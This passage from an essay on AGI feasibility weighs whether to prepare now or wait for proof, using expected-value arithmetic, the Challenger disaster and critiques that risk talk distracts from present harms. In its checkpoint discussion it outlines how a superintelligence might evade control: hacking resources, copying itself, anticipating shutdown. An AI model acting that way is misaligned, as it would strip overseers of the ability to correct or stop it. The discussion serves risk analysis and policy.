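The comparison with Pascal's mugging fits better when applied to the chance that one person's action will prevent the catastrophe. A donor who reduces a 0.5% risk by a millionth of its size has a one in 200 million chance of doing so. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry likens such efforts to voting, which few people regard as a mugging although a single vote hardly ever decides an election. A government that could reduce the risk by a tenth would have a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

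### Acting now or waiting for proof

A skeptic might accept all this and still prefer to wait until someone shows that AGI is feasible. The only proof that would convince everybody is a working AGI, and by then it would be too late to decide whether to build the first one. Earlier signs would help only if they left enough time to prepare. If training inspectors and developing reliable tests takes ten years, a five-year warning is too short.

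Suppose a program of preparation would remove a tenth of the conditional risk if it started now, but would have only an even chance of working in time if it started after the first clear signs that AGI was coming. With P(B) at 2.5%, waiting saves the whole cost of the program in the 97.5% of cases where nobody builds AGI, but leaves the overall risk 0.025 percentage points higher than starting now would. Starting now is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be at least 3,900 times as bad as paying for the program. For a $10 billion program, that threshold is $39 trillion, much less than the world produces in a year.

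If P(B) were one in a million, the program would be justified only if the catastrophe were worse than losing thousands of years of world output. Only the value of future generations could make the loss that large, and the skeptic's complaint about Pascal's mugging would then be reasonable.

This calculation counts only the money lost to a false alarm. Repeated warnings about a machine that never arrives may also lead people to ignore warnings about other technologies, and restrictions may delay useful products. In Price's main example, a false alarm would have done little harm. In January 1986, engineers at the company Thiokol argued for hours that the space shuttle *Challenger* should not launch after a freezing night, because cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers,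 and the seals failed, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. However, Price chose a warning that proved correct, and there is no comparable record of launches that engineers delayed unnecessarily.

Critics who say that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms are describing another drawback of false alarms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument from two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

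Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear of extinction does. In September 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some competition for resources, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. Their examples show that officials were dealing with present harms, but don't rule out that officials would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

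The distraction argument depends heavily on feasibility. Any time officials spend on AGI is wasted if AGI is impossible, but if it is likely, they are dividing their time between two real problems. So the argument cannot show that the risk is small. It adds a downside to the calculation above, one that matters most to people who already doubt that AGI is feasible.

The checkpoint argument supports waiting more directly. On this argument, people would get several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, keep people in the economy, deny it weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues added that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us while it depended on human labor, just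 as we depend on plants for oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable, because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources or weapons, copy itself to other computers and anticipate attempts to shut it down. This follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. An off switch would work more often against an AGI that only matched people, so someone who expects progress to stop at the human level has a better case for waiting.

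They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and agree to stop. AI models sometimes develop new abilities that no one predicted. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

The people waiting for proof of AGI may have the most trouble recognizing it. Someone convinced that AGI is impossible will tend to see each impressive system as another imitation, and may keep doing so until the last checkpoint has passed. A skeptic who wants to wait should therefore say in advance what evidence would change their mind. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics did this by saying how much particular findings would change their estimates.

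### Measures that help in either case

Some precautions are worth taking even if nobody ever builds AGI. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that these are nearly all we need, because AI threatens humanity only in combination with human frailty, such as careless design, complacent use or self-interested regulation, and we already have good reasons to reduce such failings. They accept that reducing these failings would prevent many serious risks, but they do not accept that it makes research on AGI unnecessary, since people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

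The table compares some measures of this kind with one that depends on AGI:

| Measure | Benefit if nobody builds AGI | Benefit if someone does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Keeps help with hacking or weapons from criminals | May give early warning |
| Require companies to report accidents | Exposes faults in ordinary products | Reveals patterns before they become disasters |
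| Protect power grids and hospitals from hackers | Limits attacks by criminals and hostile states | Makes it harder for a system to seize control |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Makes biological weapons harder to produce | Closes one route to mass killing |
| Study how to shut down a superintelligence | Very little | Could be decisive |

Even measures that help in both cases may have a drawback. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can make a life-saving ban less likely, and that people who hope for a ban should also plan how to use accidents and near misses to win support for it. A feasibility skeptic can largely disregard this worry,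 because preventing the accident does no later harm if the stronger system is never built.

In the last row of the table, doubt about feasibility should change what people do. A government that gives AGI a 2.5% chance has reason to fund some research of this kind if the research could realistically reduce the risk, but a government that gives it one chance in a million would do better to spend the money on the other four.
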